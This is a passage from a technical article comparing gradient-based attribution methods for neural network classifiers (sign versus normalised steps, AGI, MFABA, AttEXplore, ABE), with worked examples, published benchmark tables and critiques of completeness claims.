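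The multiplication also removes most of the noise that makes sign maps hard to read. In the earlier image example, the relevant 1% of the inputs account for only 1% of the sign map, but they receive 91% of the credit for a sign step and 99.99% for a normalised gradient step. Under a sign step, a pixel with a gradient of 10⁻⁹ from rounding error still moves by the full ε, but it receives almost no credit.

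The attribution reflects the gradient's magnitude only if the method multiplies by the gradient after taking the sign. The sign-based update in *Matryoshka attribution* omits this multiplication.

However, the scores from a single step are all positive or zero, so, unlike a sign map, they don't show whether the step raised or lowered a feature. For example, the feature x₂ has a negative gradient but receives positive credit, because the step lowers x₂, which raises f.

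Absolute and squared gradients rank features in the same order, so a single step of either kind gives the same insertion and deletion scores. That order is not always the best one. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model and a deletion test that sets features to zero, any attribution that ranks features by weight times input gets the best possible score. In the earlier deletion example, that ranking gives an area of 0.025. Both kinds of step put x₁ first and leave x₂ and x₃ tied, which gives an area of 0.125 if the test removes x₃ before x₂ and 0.275 if it removes x₂ before x₃.

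### Credit over several steps

Over several steps, sign steps add up a feature's absolute gradients, while normalised steps add up its squared gradients, each divided by the length of the gradient vector at that step. Squaring favours a feature with one large gradient over one with several moderate gradients. Suppose features A and B each have the same gradients on both kinds of path, and ε = 0.1.

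| | Gradient of A | Gradient of B | Credit A, B (sign) | Credit A, B (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.050, 0.090 | 0.024, 0.079 |
| Step 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.050, 0 | 0.050, 0 |
| Total | | | 0.100, 0.090 | 0.074, 0.079 |

A ranks first with the sign steps and B ranks first with the normalised steps, even though both versions rank A and B in the same order at each step. B stops affecting the output after the first step, as might happen when a ReLU unit becomes inactive.

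In a real network, the two paths also separate after the first step because they move in different directions. The gradients along them then differ, which can change the ranking further. In a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the number of steps does not affect the ranking.

### Adversarial Gradient Integration

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, and Pan, Li and Zhu (2021) object in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* that the choice is often arbitrary. If a black image and white noise both carry no signal, it is unclear why one should be preferred. Their method, Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), uses an adversarial example instead. It integrates gradients along the path of the attack that changes the prediction from the true class to a chosen false class, to explain what distinguishes the two.

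Let u be the gradient of the true class's output and v the gradient of the false class's output. AGI's algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a false class and start at the original image.
2. Compute u and v at the current image.
3. Set the step to d = ε·sign(v), which raises the false class's output.
4. Subtract uᵢdᵢ from the running score of each feature i.
5. Add d to the image and return to step 2, until the model predicts the false class or the number of steps reaches a maximum.
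6. Repeat for other randomly chosen false classes and add up the maps.

The algorithm subtracts in step 4 because AGI is defined as an integral from the adversarial example back to the original image, while the attack moves in the opposite direction. For ImageNet, Pan and colleagues used 20 false classes, a step size of 0.05 and, with Inception v3, at most 20 steps per class.

The definition and the algorithm use different steps. In the definition, the path is one of steepest ascent, and the image moves along the normalised gradient, v/‖v‖₂. The algorithm also divides v by its length but then takes the sign, so the division doesn't affect the result. Pan and colleagues say they use the sign because gradient ascent can get stuck at a local maximum, and signed gradients make it easier to cross the decision boundary.

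This reason supports longer steps more than it supports the sign. Steps along the raw gradient shrink near a local maximum, but normalised steps keep their length. With the same ε, a sign step is up to √d times as long as a normalised one, or up to 388 times for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. It can therefore jump over small bumps that would stop the normalised step, but a normalised step with a larger ε could do so too. A path of sign steps could still get trapped, so Pan and colleagues limit the number of steps. They don't compare sign steps with normalised steps in their experiments.

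The argument for steepest ascent is also incomplete. Pan and colleagues want the shortest path in the space of the network's last hidden layer, where the class scores are linear, and they expect steepest ascent in the input to produce a straight line there. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of that layer with respect to the input, and w the weights of the false class. The input gradient of that class's score is Jᵀw. A small step along this gradient moves the hidden layer in the direction JJᵀw, and a sign step moves it in the direction J·sign(Jᵀw). Both directions generally differ from w.

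### How AGI divides the credit

AGI climbs one function and explains another, so its credit is not simply an absolute or squared gradient. In one step of the algorithm, feature i receives

−ε·uᵢ·sign(vᵢ).

The size of this score is ε|uᵢ|, or ε times the absolute gradient of the true class's output. The score is positive if uᵢ and vᵢ have opposite signs, because changing the feature then raises one class's output and lowers the other's. It is negative if the signs agree, because the step that raises the false class's output also raises the true class's. The size of vᵢ doesn't affect the score unless vᵢ is zero.

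Under the definition, the credit for a step of length ε is −ε·uᵢvᵢ/‖v‖₂, which depends on the size of both gradients. The table uses the running example as the true class and adds a false class whose gradient, (−0.1, 0.7, 0.1, −0.7), has length 1. It lists the credits in multiples of ε.

| Feature | True class, u | False class, v | Credit, algorithm | Credit, definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
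| x₂ | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| x₃ | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.03 |
| x₄ | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The algorithm ranks x₁ first because the true class depends on it strongly, but the definition ranks x₂ first because x₁ has little effect on the false class and so hardly moves. In AGI, unlike in the single-function case, taking the sign can therefore change the ranking after one step.

The difference disappears with two classes if the outputs are probabilities. The two probabilities sum to 1, so v = −u. The algorithm then assigns each feature ε|uᵢ| and the definition assigns it ε·uᵢ²/‖u‖₂, as in the single-function case. With more classes, u is minus the sum of the false classes' gradients, so an individual false class's gradient can have the same sign as the true class's on some features.

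With small enough steps, AGI's scores for one false class add up to the fall in the true class's output along the path. When the maps for 20 false classes are added, the total is the sum of 20 such falls, each with a different endpoint, so it no longer equals the change in output between the image and any single baseline.

Pan and colleagues tested AGI on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table compares it with the saliency map and Integrated Gradients.

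| Method | Insertion, Inception v3 | Insertion, ResNet-152 | Deletion, Inception v3 | Deletion, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.294 | 0.262 | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| Saliency map | 0.537 | 0.407 | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| AGI, 1 false class | 0.408 | 0.405 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| AGI, 20 false classes | 0.561 | 0.503 | 0.048 | 0.060 |

With a single false class, AGI scored below the saliency map on insertion in both networks, so its advantage depends on combining several classes. It also did worse than Integrated Gradients on deletion. Pan and colleagues give the deletion result little weight because removing pixels can itself act as an adversarial change, which they argue makes very low deletion scores less informative.

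The choice of false class affects individual maps. For a picture of a koala in a tree, AGI highlighted only the animal when the false class was toilet tissue, but also highlighted part of the trunk when the false class was polecat. This may be because koalas live in trees and polecats do not.

### MFABA

MFABA follows an untargeted attack, which can end in any wrong class, so it needs only one path per image. In the ablation tests in *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (2024), untargeted attacks gave higher insertion scores than targeted ones, while deletion scores differed little.

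The attack raises the loss L until the predicted class changes, which typically takes 3 to 10 steps. In both the smooth version (sign steps) and the sharp version (normalised gradient steps), feature i receives

Σⱼ ½(gᵢ at xⱼ + gᵢ at xⱼ₊₁) · (its displacement from xⱼ to xⱼ₊₁),

where g is the gradient of L. Zhu and colleagues derive the formula from a second-order Taylor expansion, in which they replace the second derivatives by the difference between the gradients at the two ends of the step. The result is the trapezoid rule for approximating an integral.

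Averaging the gradients reduces the error from the loss's curvature. For example, suppose L(x) = x² and x moves from 1 to 1.1, so that L rises by 0.21. The gradient at the start is 2, which gives a credit of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The gradient at the end is 2.2, so the average is 2.1, which gives the correct credit of 0.21. Averaging takes little extra computation, because the attack already needs the gradient at the end of each step to compute the next one.

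The averaging also changes the credit for a sign step. If g is the gradient at the start of a step of size η and g′ the gradient at the end, feature i receives

(η/2)·(|gᵢ| + sign(gᵢ)·gᵢ′).

If the gradient keeps its sign, a feature's credit is η times the average of the two absolute gradients. If the sign changes, the credit can be negative. A feature whose gradient goes from 0.3 to −0.5 receives −0.1η, because moving the feature first raised the loss and then lowered it by more. Using only the starting gradient would have given it 0.3η.

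For the same two gradients, the sharp version multiplies this credit by |gᵢ|/‖g‖₂. After one step, the smooth and sharp versions therefore rank features identically if the gradient hardly changes, but may rank them differently if it changes a lot.

MFABA explains the softmax probability rather than the raw score. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the reason with three classes whose scores change from (0.4, 0.5, 0.55) to (0.5, 0.65, 0.6). The prediction switches from the third class to the second. The third class's score rises, but its probability falls from 35.6% to 33.8%, which is consistent with the switch.

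### The minus sign in MFABA's pseudocode

The pseudocode in MFABA's appendix negates the displacement, but the formula doesn't, so the pseudocode flips the sign of every score. In the running example, with f as the loss, one sign step would give (−0.09, −0.03, −0.03, −0.01), and a test that takes the highest scores first would begin with x₄ and end with x₁.

The minus sign would be correct if the gradients were those of the class's probability. The probability falls along the path, so multiplying its gradient by the displacement gives mostly negative numbers, and the minus sign makes them positive. But the pseudocode adds the step to the image, which raises the loss only if the gradients are those of the loss. The minus sign and the added step therefore can't both be right for the same function.

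The pseudocode takes the last gradient from the target f and all the others from L. If f is the probability, the average over the final step mixes gradients that point in opposite directions. If f is another name for the loss, this problem disappears, but the minus sign is wrong. The update also leaves out the learning rate, so a smooth step as written would change every value by 1.

The published scores probably do not come from a reversed ranking, since MFABA's insertion scores are much higher than the saliency map's in the same table. Anyone implementing the method from the paper should start from the formula and check that the attribution scores add up to the rise in loss.

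### Smooth and sharp steps compared

The MFABA paper appears to contain the only direct published comparison of sign and normalised steps as attribution paths. The sharp version leads by only a small margin in the table.

| Network | Insertion, smooth | Insertion, sharp | Deletion, smooth | Deletion, sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.5368 | 0.5407 | 0.0640 | 0.0627 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.3211 | 0.3237 | 0.0574 | 0.0566 |
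| VGG16 | 0.2808 | 0.2856 | 0.0424 | 0.0410 |

The insertion scores differ by 0.7% to 1.7%. Zhu and colleagues give no margins of error, so the differences may be due to chance. On a third measure, the area under the accuracy information curve, the smooth version did better on Inception v3, the sharp version did better on ResNet-50, and the two tied on VGG16. The differences between methods are much larger. On Inception v3, Integrated Gradients scored 0.3215 on insertion and AGI scored 0.4629.

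The gaps may be small because absolute and squared gradients have the same ordering. The paper doesn't compare the two versions' rankings, so this is an inference. It is consistent with the short paths, since the gradient has little opportunity to change in 3 to 10 steps. If it is correct, the scores provide little evidence about whether absolute or squared gradients better describe the features' contributions, because insertion and deletion don't measure that difference.

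The two paths being compared may also differ in length. The paper gives a single learning rate of 0.01 and a maximum of 50 steps. If both versions used these settings, the sharp path would be at most 0.5 long, while a single smooth step on a 299 × 299 colour image could be about 5 long.

Other methods allow a partial test of the shared-ordering explanation. *IDGI* (2023) keeps the path of an existing method but divides each step's credit differently, by replacing the step from xⱼ to xⱼ₊₁ with a movement along the gradient. According to *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024), this movement has length (f(xⱼ₊₁) − f(xⱼ))/‖g‖₂. Multiplying it by the gradient gives feature i the share gᵢ²/‖g‖₂² of the step's change in output. This is the same share as in a normalised gradient step, even though the path doesn't follow the gradient.

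Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, also use the squared gradient, but their method, ERIG, gives each feature a share proportional to exp(gᵢ²/τ). A larger τ makes the shares more equal. With τ = 3, the value they recommend, the features in the running example keep the same order as under IDGI, but their shares are 29.9%, 23.6%, 23.6% and 22.9% instead of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%.

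On five of six ImageNet networks, the insertion scores of ERIG and IDGI differed by less than 0.015, as the shared order would suggest. But on MobileNetV4, ERIG scored 0.412 and IDGI 0.283. Both methods started from a black image and used 200 steps, so a shared order at each step doesn't guarantee similar totals over a long path. MFABA's paths are much shorter, so the explanation is more plausible there.

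Myana and colleagues report that ERIG beat the strongest competing methods by only 0.44% on average in ranking-based tests, but improved on the next-best method by about 24% in localisation and about 47-fold in attribution stability. Localisation and stability tests might distinguish smooth from sharp MFABA more clearly than insertion and deletion tests do.

### AttEXplore and the choice of attack

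AttEXplore also takes sign steps, but it averages the gradient over several altered copies of the image. It adds noise to each copy and randomly rescales its frequencies (low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high ones carry edges and fine textures). If ḡ is the mean gradient, the step is η·sign(ḡ) and the credit for feature i is η|ḡᵢ|. A feature whose gradient varies randomly in sign between copies therefore receives little credit, although it still moves by the full η.

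In *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced AttEXplore's source of gradients with nine other attacks. They tested the replacements on 1,000 ImageNet images and five networks, including two vision transformers, MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16. The table gives the insertion scores of AttEXplore and five of the replacements.

| Source of gradients | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | MaxViT-T | ViT-B/16 |
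|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AttEXplore | 0.461 | 0.412 | 0.303 | 0.588 | 0.472 |
| BIM (repeated sign steps) | 0.406 | 0.271 | 0.216 | 0.457 | 0.356 |
| MIM (adds momentum) | 0.419 | 0.286 | 0.224 | 0.407 | 0.326 |
| SIA (randomly transformed copies) | 0.395 | 0.287 | 0.211 | 0.455 | 0.361 |
| MIG (Integrated Gradients with momentum) | 0.534 | 0.435 | 0.349 | 0.525 | 0.498 |
| GRA (gradients from nearby points) | 0.497 | 0.438 | 0.326 | 0.636 | 0.410 |

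AttEXplore++, an improved version of AttEXplore, uses MIG or GRA, depending on the network. Its insertion scores are 0.025 to 0.072 higher than AttEXplore's, but its deletion scores are worse on all five networks, by 0.003 to 0.046. Choosing the attack for each network may exaggerate the gain in insertion, because the paper reports no separate set of images for making that choice. The paper's text and table are inconsistent in some cases about which attack scored best. For example, MIG has the best insertion score on ResNet-50 according to the text, but GRA's score is slightly higher in the table.

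The paper concludes that attacks which transfer better to other networks also give better explanations. Its results support this only in part. MIM usually transfers better than BIM but gave lower insertion scores on both vision transformers. SIA, which is also designed for transfer, scored below BIM on three of the five networks.

The results also don't show that MIG does better because of a better path. In the AttEXplore++ paper's formula, the attack's gradient information determines both the movement and the credit each input feature receives, so MIG may do better because it multiplies each movement by a more informative quantity. Momentum also complicates the interpretation because it mixes in gradients from earlier points. If the method multiplies the displacement by this mixture, the scores no longer add up to the change in loss, even with very small steps.

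Changing the attack can still affect insertion scores far more than replacing the sign. On Inception v3, the nine attacks scored between 0.395 and 0.534, a spread of about 0.14. MFABA's smooth and sharp versions differed by 0.004 on the same network. The experiments used different settings, but this doesn't come close to explaining a 35-fold difference.

### ABE's general algorithm and experiments

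The general algorithm of ABE, the framework of 17 attribution methods, computes the usual path attribution sum, with the gradient of the loss taken at the start of each step. A separate, interchangeable update method chooses each step, which can be a step toward a baseline, a sign step or a normalised gradient step. Zhu and colleagues prove that the scores are complete for any update method, but their proof treats the first-order Taylor approximation as exact. For a curved function, completeness holds only in the limit of very small steps. In the example with L(x) = x², ABE's algorithm gives 0.2 for the step from 1 to 1.1, although the loss increases by 0.21.

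The ABE paper also varies the attack inside AttEXplore and finds that MIG and GRA give better results than BIM on all the networks tested. This agrees with the AttEXplore++ paper, but the two papers share most of their authors and use the same five networks, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

ABE's image tests suggest that a short sign path may add little to the plain gradient. If the gradient hardly changes along the path, MFABA's smooth version ranks features by the absolute gradient of the loss, much as a saliency map does. The scores of the two methods are close on the three convolutional networks:

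| Network | Insertion, saliency map | Insertion, MFABA | Deletion, saliency map | Deletion, MFABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.533 | 0.539 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.315 | 0.320 | 0.057 | 0.056 |
| VGG16 | 0.270 | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.041 |

The insertion scores differ more on the vision transformers. MFABA scored lower than the saliency map on MaxViT-T (0.441 against 0.490) but higher on ViT-B/16 (0.398 against 0.337).

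The MFABA paper reported a much larger advantage over the saliency map, with insertion scores on Inception v3 of 0.537 for MFABA and 0.279 for the saliency map. MFABA's score is almost the same in both papers, so the difference comes from the saliency map's score. One possible reason is that some implementations rank pixels by the signed gradient and others by its absolute value, but the papers don't include this detail. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the saliency map scored 0.537 on Inception v3, close to ABE's figure.

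The measured speeds also differ. The MFABA paper reports 51.6 explanations per second for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, against 6.8 for Integrated Gradients and 0.28 for AGI. In ABE's tests, MFABA produced 8.8 per second, fewer than Integrated Gradients at 11.9. The MFABA paper's figures come from processing many images at once, which may explain part of the difference.

In ABE's experiments with two classifiers of IMDb film reviews, methods that use attack paths did much worse on deletion than Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients scored 0.095 and 0.102, while MFABA scored 0.519 and 0.573, AttEXplore 0.478 and 0.632, and AGI 0.598 and 0.902. A score of 0.902 means that the classifier remained confident as the test removed the words that AGI had ranked highest.

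The loss of direction may contribute to this result. A sign path can give high positive credit to a word that counts against the predicted class, and removing such a word makes the classifier more confident. The saliency map, which also ignores direction if it uses absolute gradients, did badly too, with scores of 0.701 and 0.608. But the same problem should also lower insertion scores, and MFABA and AttEXplore scored between 0.88 and 0.91 on insertion, close to Integrated Gradients. The loss of direction is therefore at best a partial explanation.

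### Newer path methods

Recent work has changed the path in many ways without isolating the effect of the sign. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several path methods besides AGI. One, Guided Integrated Gradients, moves the features with the smallest gradients first, to avoid regions where large gradients add noise. Another, IG², follows steeper gradients to avoid regions where the output has stopped changing. These methods differ from AGI in both their endpoints and their steps, so comparing their scores with AGI's would not show what the sign contributes.

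*Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) keeps AttEXplore's sign step but changes the image copies used to compute the mean gradient. Its method, FAMPE, alters low and high frequencies separately, with a parameter α setting the balance. Across five networks, insertion scores differed by 19% to 36% between the best and worst values of α. FAMPE beat AttEXplore on four networks, by up to 15.4%, and tied on the fifth. Choosing α separately for each image raised the largest gain to 24.4%. As with AttEXplore++, changing the source of the gradients had a large effect while the sign step stayed the same.

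Yavari and colleagues are also more cautious about the axioms than the ABE paper. They say the scores add up to the change in loss only approximately, and only if the mean gradient over the altered copies is close to the gradient at the current image. They add that this doesn't establish the sensitivity axiom, because the end of a FAMPE path generally differs from the original image in many features, not just one.

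Their results are another reason to be cautious about insertion scores. On MaxViT-T, FAMPE raised the pointing game score by up to 8.1 percentage points. The pointing game tests whether the highest attribution falls inside the labelled object. On the other networks, a higher insertion score did not consistently mean better localisation. Yavari and colleagues note that insertion measures agreement with the model, while localisation measures agreement with the labelled object. They recommend checking any method tuned on insertion with an independent measure.

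## When sign steps make an attribution misleading

A path of sign steps can produce misleading scores even though the method multiplies every movement by the gradient. The path may move a feature with a small gradient into a region where the model responds to it much more strongly, so the scores reflect the model's behavior there rather than at the input. The path may also jump back and forth across a ridge in the function, and the method then counts a rise in output at every jump that never happens. Comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output can reveal this second problem but not the first.

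### A path that enters another region

Consider the function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 4·max(0, x₂ − 0.5),

with the input at (0, 0). The gradient there is (1, 0.1), so x₁ matters ten times as much as x₂. Once x₂ passes 0.5, the function has a steep ramp and the gradient becomes (1, 4.1).

Sign steps change both features by the same amount, so the path follows the diagonal to (1, 1). Steps along the gradient change x₂ only a tenth as much as x₁, so the path reaches (1, 0.1), well short of the ramp. The table gives the exact path attributions.

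| Path | End point | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ | Change in f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign steps | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Gradient steps | (1, 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

On the sign path, x₂ receives an attribution of 0.05 before it reaches the ramp and 2.05 afterwards. Its attribution overtakes that of x₁ when both features have moved by about 0.65.

Both rows add up correctly. Since f is the sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂, every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the same credits, including the straight line that Integrated Gradients uses. The two rows differ only because the paths end at different points.

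The sign path correctly shows which feature could change the output most if each may move by up to 1. Raising x₂ alone to 1 adds 2.1 to the output, while raising x₁ alone adds 1. The gradient path is misleading for this purpose. But someone who wants to know what matters near (0, 0) would wrongly conclude from the sign path that x₂ matters most. People will probably read a heat map laid over an image in this local way.

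The risk grows with the length of the path. With the settings of Pan and colleagues, AGI can move a feature by up to 1.0 (20 steps of 0.05). MFABA's settings allow 0.5 (50 steps of 0.01), but its attacks typically end after 3 to 10 steps, which would move a feature by 0.03 to 0.1. A gradient path can also reach the ramp, but only after x₁ has moved by 5. In an image, sign steps move thousands of pixels with small gradients the full distance, and any of those gradients could become large along the way.

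Integrated Gradients has a related weakness. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, moved a bump in a two-variable function around a circle and recorded the attribution at a fixed point. The bump stayed far from that point, but the attribution changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to the point. They call such effects "shadows". Integrated Gradients follows its path from the distant baseline to the input, whereas an attack starts at the input, so stopping the attack earlier removes the distant part of its path.

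Sundararajan and colleagues warn against using an adversarial example as a baseline, because the attributions can include artefacts of the perturbation. Their example is a picture of a microscope altered to score zero for "elephant". The attacks in AGI and MFABA end at an altered copy of the input, so the comparison doesn't involve an unrelated object, but their attributions still explain the difference between the input and a copy that the attack constructed.

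In the MFABA paper, Zhu and colleagues try to exclude unsuitable points from the path. They call a point "aggressive" if it has a higher loss than the input and lies within a given distance of it. They argue that non-aggressive points on a straight path distort the attributions, and support this by comparing heat maps with and without such points. The loss condition would not exclude the ramp. If f is the loss, every point on the diagonal after the start has a higher loss than the input, so only the distance limit can stop the path in time.

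### A path that jumps across a ridge

The function f(x₁, x₂) = 0.5x₁ − |x₂| has a ridge along x₂ = 0, where the slope in x₂ jumps from 1 to −1. Suppose the input is (0, 0.05) and the method takes ten sign steps of 0.1.

The gradient at the start is (0.5, −1), so the first step raises x₁ by 0.1 and lowers x₂ from 0.05 to −0.05, on the other side of the ridge. The gradient with respect to x₂ is now 1, so the next step takes x₂ back to 0.05. After ten steps the input is at (1, 0.05), with x₂ back at its starting value, and the output has risen by 0.5, all of it due to x₁.

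If the method uses the gradient at the start of each step, x₂ receives a score of (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.1 on the way down and 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 on the way back. Over ten steps, its score is 1.0, while x₁ scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1.5, three times the actual change, and rank x₂ first. This error occurs because the method applies the starting slope to the whole step, although f gains 0.05 as x₂ approaches the ridge and loses 0.05 on the other side.

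MFABA's formula averages the gradients at both ends of the step. For x₂ the average of −1 and 1 is 0, so x₂ correctly gets an attribution of 0, and x₁ gets 0.5. The average is exact here because the ridge lies in the middle of each step. If x₂ started at 0.02 instead, the first step would take it to −0.08. The change in x₂ alone would lower the output by 0.06, but the formula would still give x₂ an attribution of 0. The next step would undo both the movement and the error, so the total would be right after an even number of steps and wrong by 0.06 after an odd number.

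Normalised gradient steps of fixed length can overshoot the ridge too. A step of length 0.1 raises x₁ by 0.045 and lowers x₂ from 0.05 to −0.039. After ten such steps, the credit computed from the gradient at the start of each step totals 0.224 for x₁ and 0.894 for x₂. The sum is five times the actual change of 0.224, a larger relative error than with sign steps.

The sign matters more if the ridge is rounded, as in f = 0.5x₁ − x₂², because the gradient with respect to x₂ shrinks near the top. Normalised steps of length 0.1 turn toward the x₁ direction, and x₂ settles close to 0. Over ten steps, x₂ receives an attribution of about 0.003, close to its actual contribution of 0.0025. Sign steps of 0.1 don't shrink with the gradient, so x₂ keeps moving between 0.05 and −0.05 and receives an attribution of 0.1, although its actual contribution is 0.

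AGI limits the number of steps, which eventually stops a path that loops around a local maximum. Before then, AGI can accumulate false credit because it uses the gradients from the start of each step. If a feature's gradients for the true class and the false class both change sign at every step, its credits keep the same sign and add up. If only the false class's gradient changes sign, the credits alternate in sign and largely cancel.

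### The error rates in the MFABA paper

Zhu and colleagues tested whether averaging the gradients makes MFABA's scores add up better. They compared MFABA with a "vanilla" version that uses only the first-order Taylor expansion, and therefore only the gradient at the start of each step.

| Dataset and network | Error rate, start-of-step gradients | Error rate, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.2613 | 0.01165 |
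| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.10221 | 0.04192 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 0.02058 | 0.01165 |

The paper defines the error rate as

|Σᵢ attribution of feature i / (L(xₙ) − L(x₀))|,

where L is the loss, x₀ the original image and xₙ the last point of the attack. This is the ratio of the summed scores to the change in loss, so a complete method would score 1, not 0. Taken literally, the CIFAR-10 row means that MFABA's scores add up to only 1.2% of the change in loss, while the vanilla version's add up to 26%. The averaged gradients would then be much worse.

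Zhu and colleagues treat lower values as better, so they probably calculated the relative error, which is the difference between the sum and the change in loss, divided by the change in loss. If so, averaging reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 26% to 1.2%. For the ridge function, the printed formula gives 3 with start-of-step gradients and 1 with averaged ones, while the relative error is 2 and 0.

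The value 0.01165 also appears twice, for different datasets and networks. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error is more likely. If the CIFAR-10 entry is the wrong one, the most striking improvement in the table disappears. The CIFAR-100 row doesn't have this problem, and its error falls by a factor of about 2.4.

If the relative-error reading is correct, the table supports averaging, but it doesn't show why the vanilla version was wrong. Jumps across ridges would make its sum too large, while a loss that steepens during each step would make it too small, and the absolute value in the printed formula makes these errors indistinguishable. It would also hide the reversed sign in MFABA's pseudocode, because a ratio of −1 becomes 1. The table covers only the total, so it can't show whether that total is divided correctly among the pixels.

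### When small steps are enough

Zhu and colleagues attach a condition to the ABE paper's claim that completeness holds for any update method. Each step must stay in the neighbourhood of the current point, which limits the step's size but not its direction.

A step Δ changes the output by g·Δ + r, where g is the gradient at the start and r is the part that the linear approximation misses and the ABE proof leaves out. The scores therefore add up to the change in output minus the sum of all the r's. If moving the input changes the gradient by at most λ times the distance moved, then |r| is at most ½λ‖Δ‖₂². For a path of total length ℓ with T equal steps, the error in the sum is at most

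λℓ²/(2T),

so twice as many steps along a path of the same length halve this limit.

The length in this formula is Euclidean, so a sign step can be long even if it barely changes each pixel. On a 299 × 299 colour image, a sign step of 0.01 has a length of about 5.2, and the error of the linear approximation is at most about 13λ. For a normalised step of length 0.01, the error is at most 0.00005λ. The actual errors may be far below these limits, but a small ε alone does not guarantee that a sign step is short enough for the linear approximation to be accurate.

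The formula doesn't apply at a sharp ridge, where the gradient jumps and no finite λ exists. Networks with ReLU units can have such ridges, since |x₂| = ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂). At a sharp ridge, whether smaller steps help depends on whether the method keeps the same path. The table shows results for the ridge function, with gradients taken at the start of each step and the slope of |x₂| set to 0 on the ridge.

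| Calculation | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ | Sum | Change in f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original path, ten steps of 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Same path, each step split in two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Same path, each step split in four | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| New path, 25 steps of 0.04 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.54 |
| New path, 50 steps of 0.02 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.54 |

Splitting the steps of a fixed path halves the error each time, because the path still crosses the ridge only ten times and each wrong piece gets shorter. Rerunning the attack with smaller steps doesn't help, because it makes more jumps as they get shorter, and x₂ still gets an attribution of 1.0. (A step of exactly 0.05 happens to give the right answer, because x₂ lands on the ridge and stays there.) So even very small steps don't guarantee completeness for an update method that recalculates its direction at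 every step. Integrated Gradients avoids this because its straight line stays the same however many points the software uses.

Two recent papers on path attribution state the condition more carefully. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) describes completeness as exact for a continuous path but subject to numerical integration error for a finite number of steps. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) makes the same distinction and measures the numerical error in its experiments.

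### What completeness leaves open

A complete set of scores may still measure the wrong thing. Murphy and Shrestha describe completeness as both a strength and a burden, since a complete method must include every change in output along its path, relevant to the input or not.

The two recent papers show how few conditions a path must meet to satisfy completeness. In the genotype paper, the path passes through the genotypes of other people in the study, and the scores remain complete as long as the segments connect. To judge whether this detour is meaningful, the paper separately compares the distance to the nearest other person with the distance to the baseline. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, the path follows a causal graph, but the completeness proof holds for any such graph, so the scores still add up if the graph is wrong.

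Even when the baseline and input are fixed, there is sometimes a choice between attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from baseline to input. Raising the features one at a time and averaging over both orders gives each feature ½. Both attributions add up to the whole change, and the paper calls it somewhat subjective to prefer one.

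Pan and colleagues made a similar comparison with images, keeping AGI's adversarial end points but replacing its curved path with a straight line. The resulting heat maps were sparser and less concentrated on the object, which they blame on the straight path. But a more concentrated map isn't necessarily more faithful to the network, and the axioms they cite can't be used to choose between the paths, because both satisfy completeness.

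Completeness also applies only to the total, so the scores of a group of pixels need not predict the effect of removing them. Murphy and Shrestha tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images with Sensitivity-n, which compares the summed scores of random groups of pixels with the change in output after their removal. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.020 on ResNet-50 and 0.023 on ViT-B/16, where 0 means no relationship. Their own method, Reveal-IG, averages the model's output over random variations of the image that gradually narrow around the input. It scored highest, at about 0.08 on both models. The scores may be low partly because removing pixels produces images that are not on the attribution path.

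The ABE paper also argues for attack paths by citing impossibility theorems about attribution methods that are both complete and "linear". A method is linear in this sense if, when a function is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function. Zhu and colleagues argue that attack-based methods are not linear and so will perform better than random selection. This doesn't follow, because a theorem about one class of methods does not establish how well other methods perform. Also, for the ramp function, any exact path attribution between fixed end points meets the linear condition, and only the choice of the end point can violate it.

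### Checks for users

The simplest check is to compare the sum of the scores with the change in the function that the method differentiated. That function is the loss for MFABA and the true class's output for AGI. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check for Integrated Gradients, where 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the change. For a highly nonlinear translation model, they used 100 to 1,000 steps. If a method adds up maps for several false classes, as AGI does, users should check each class's path separately.

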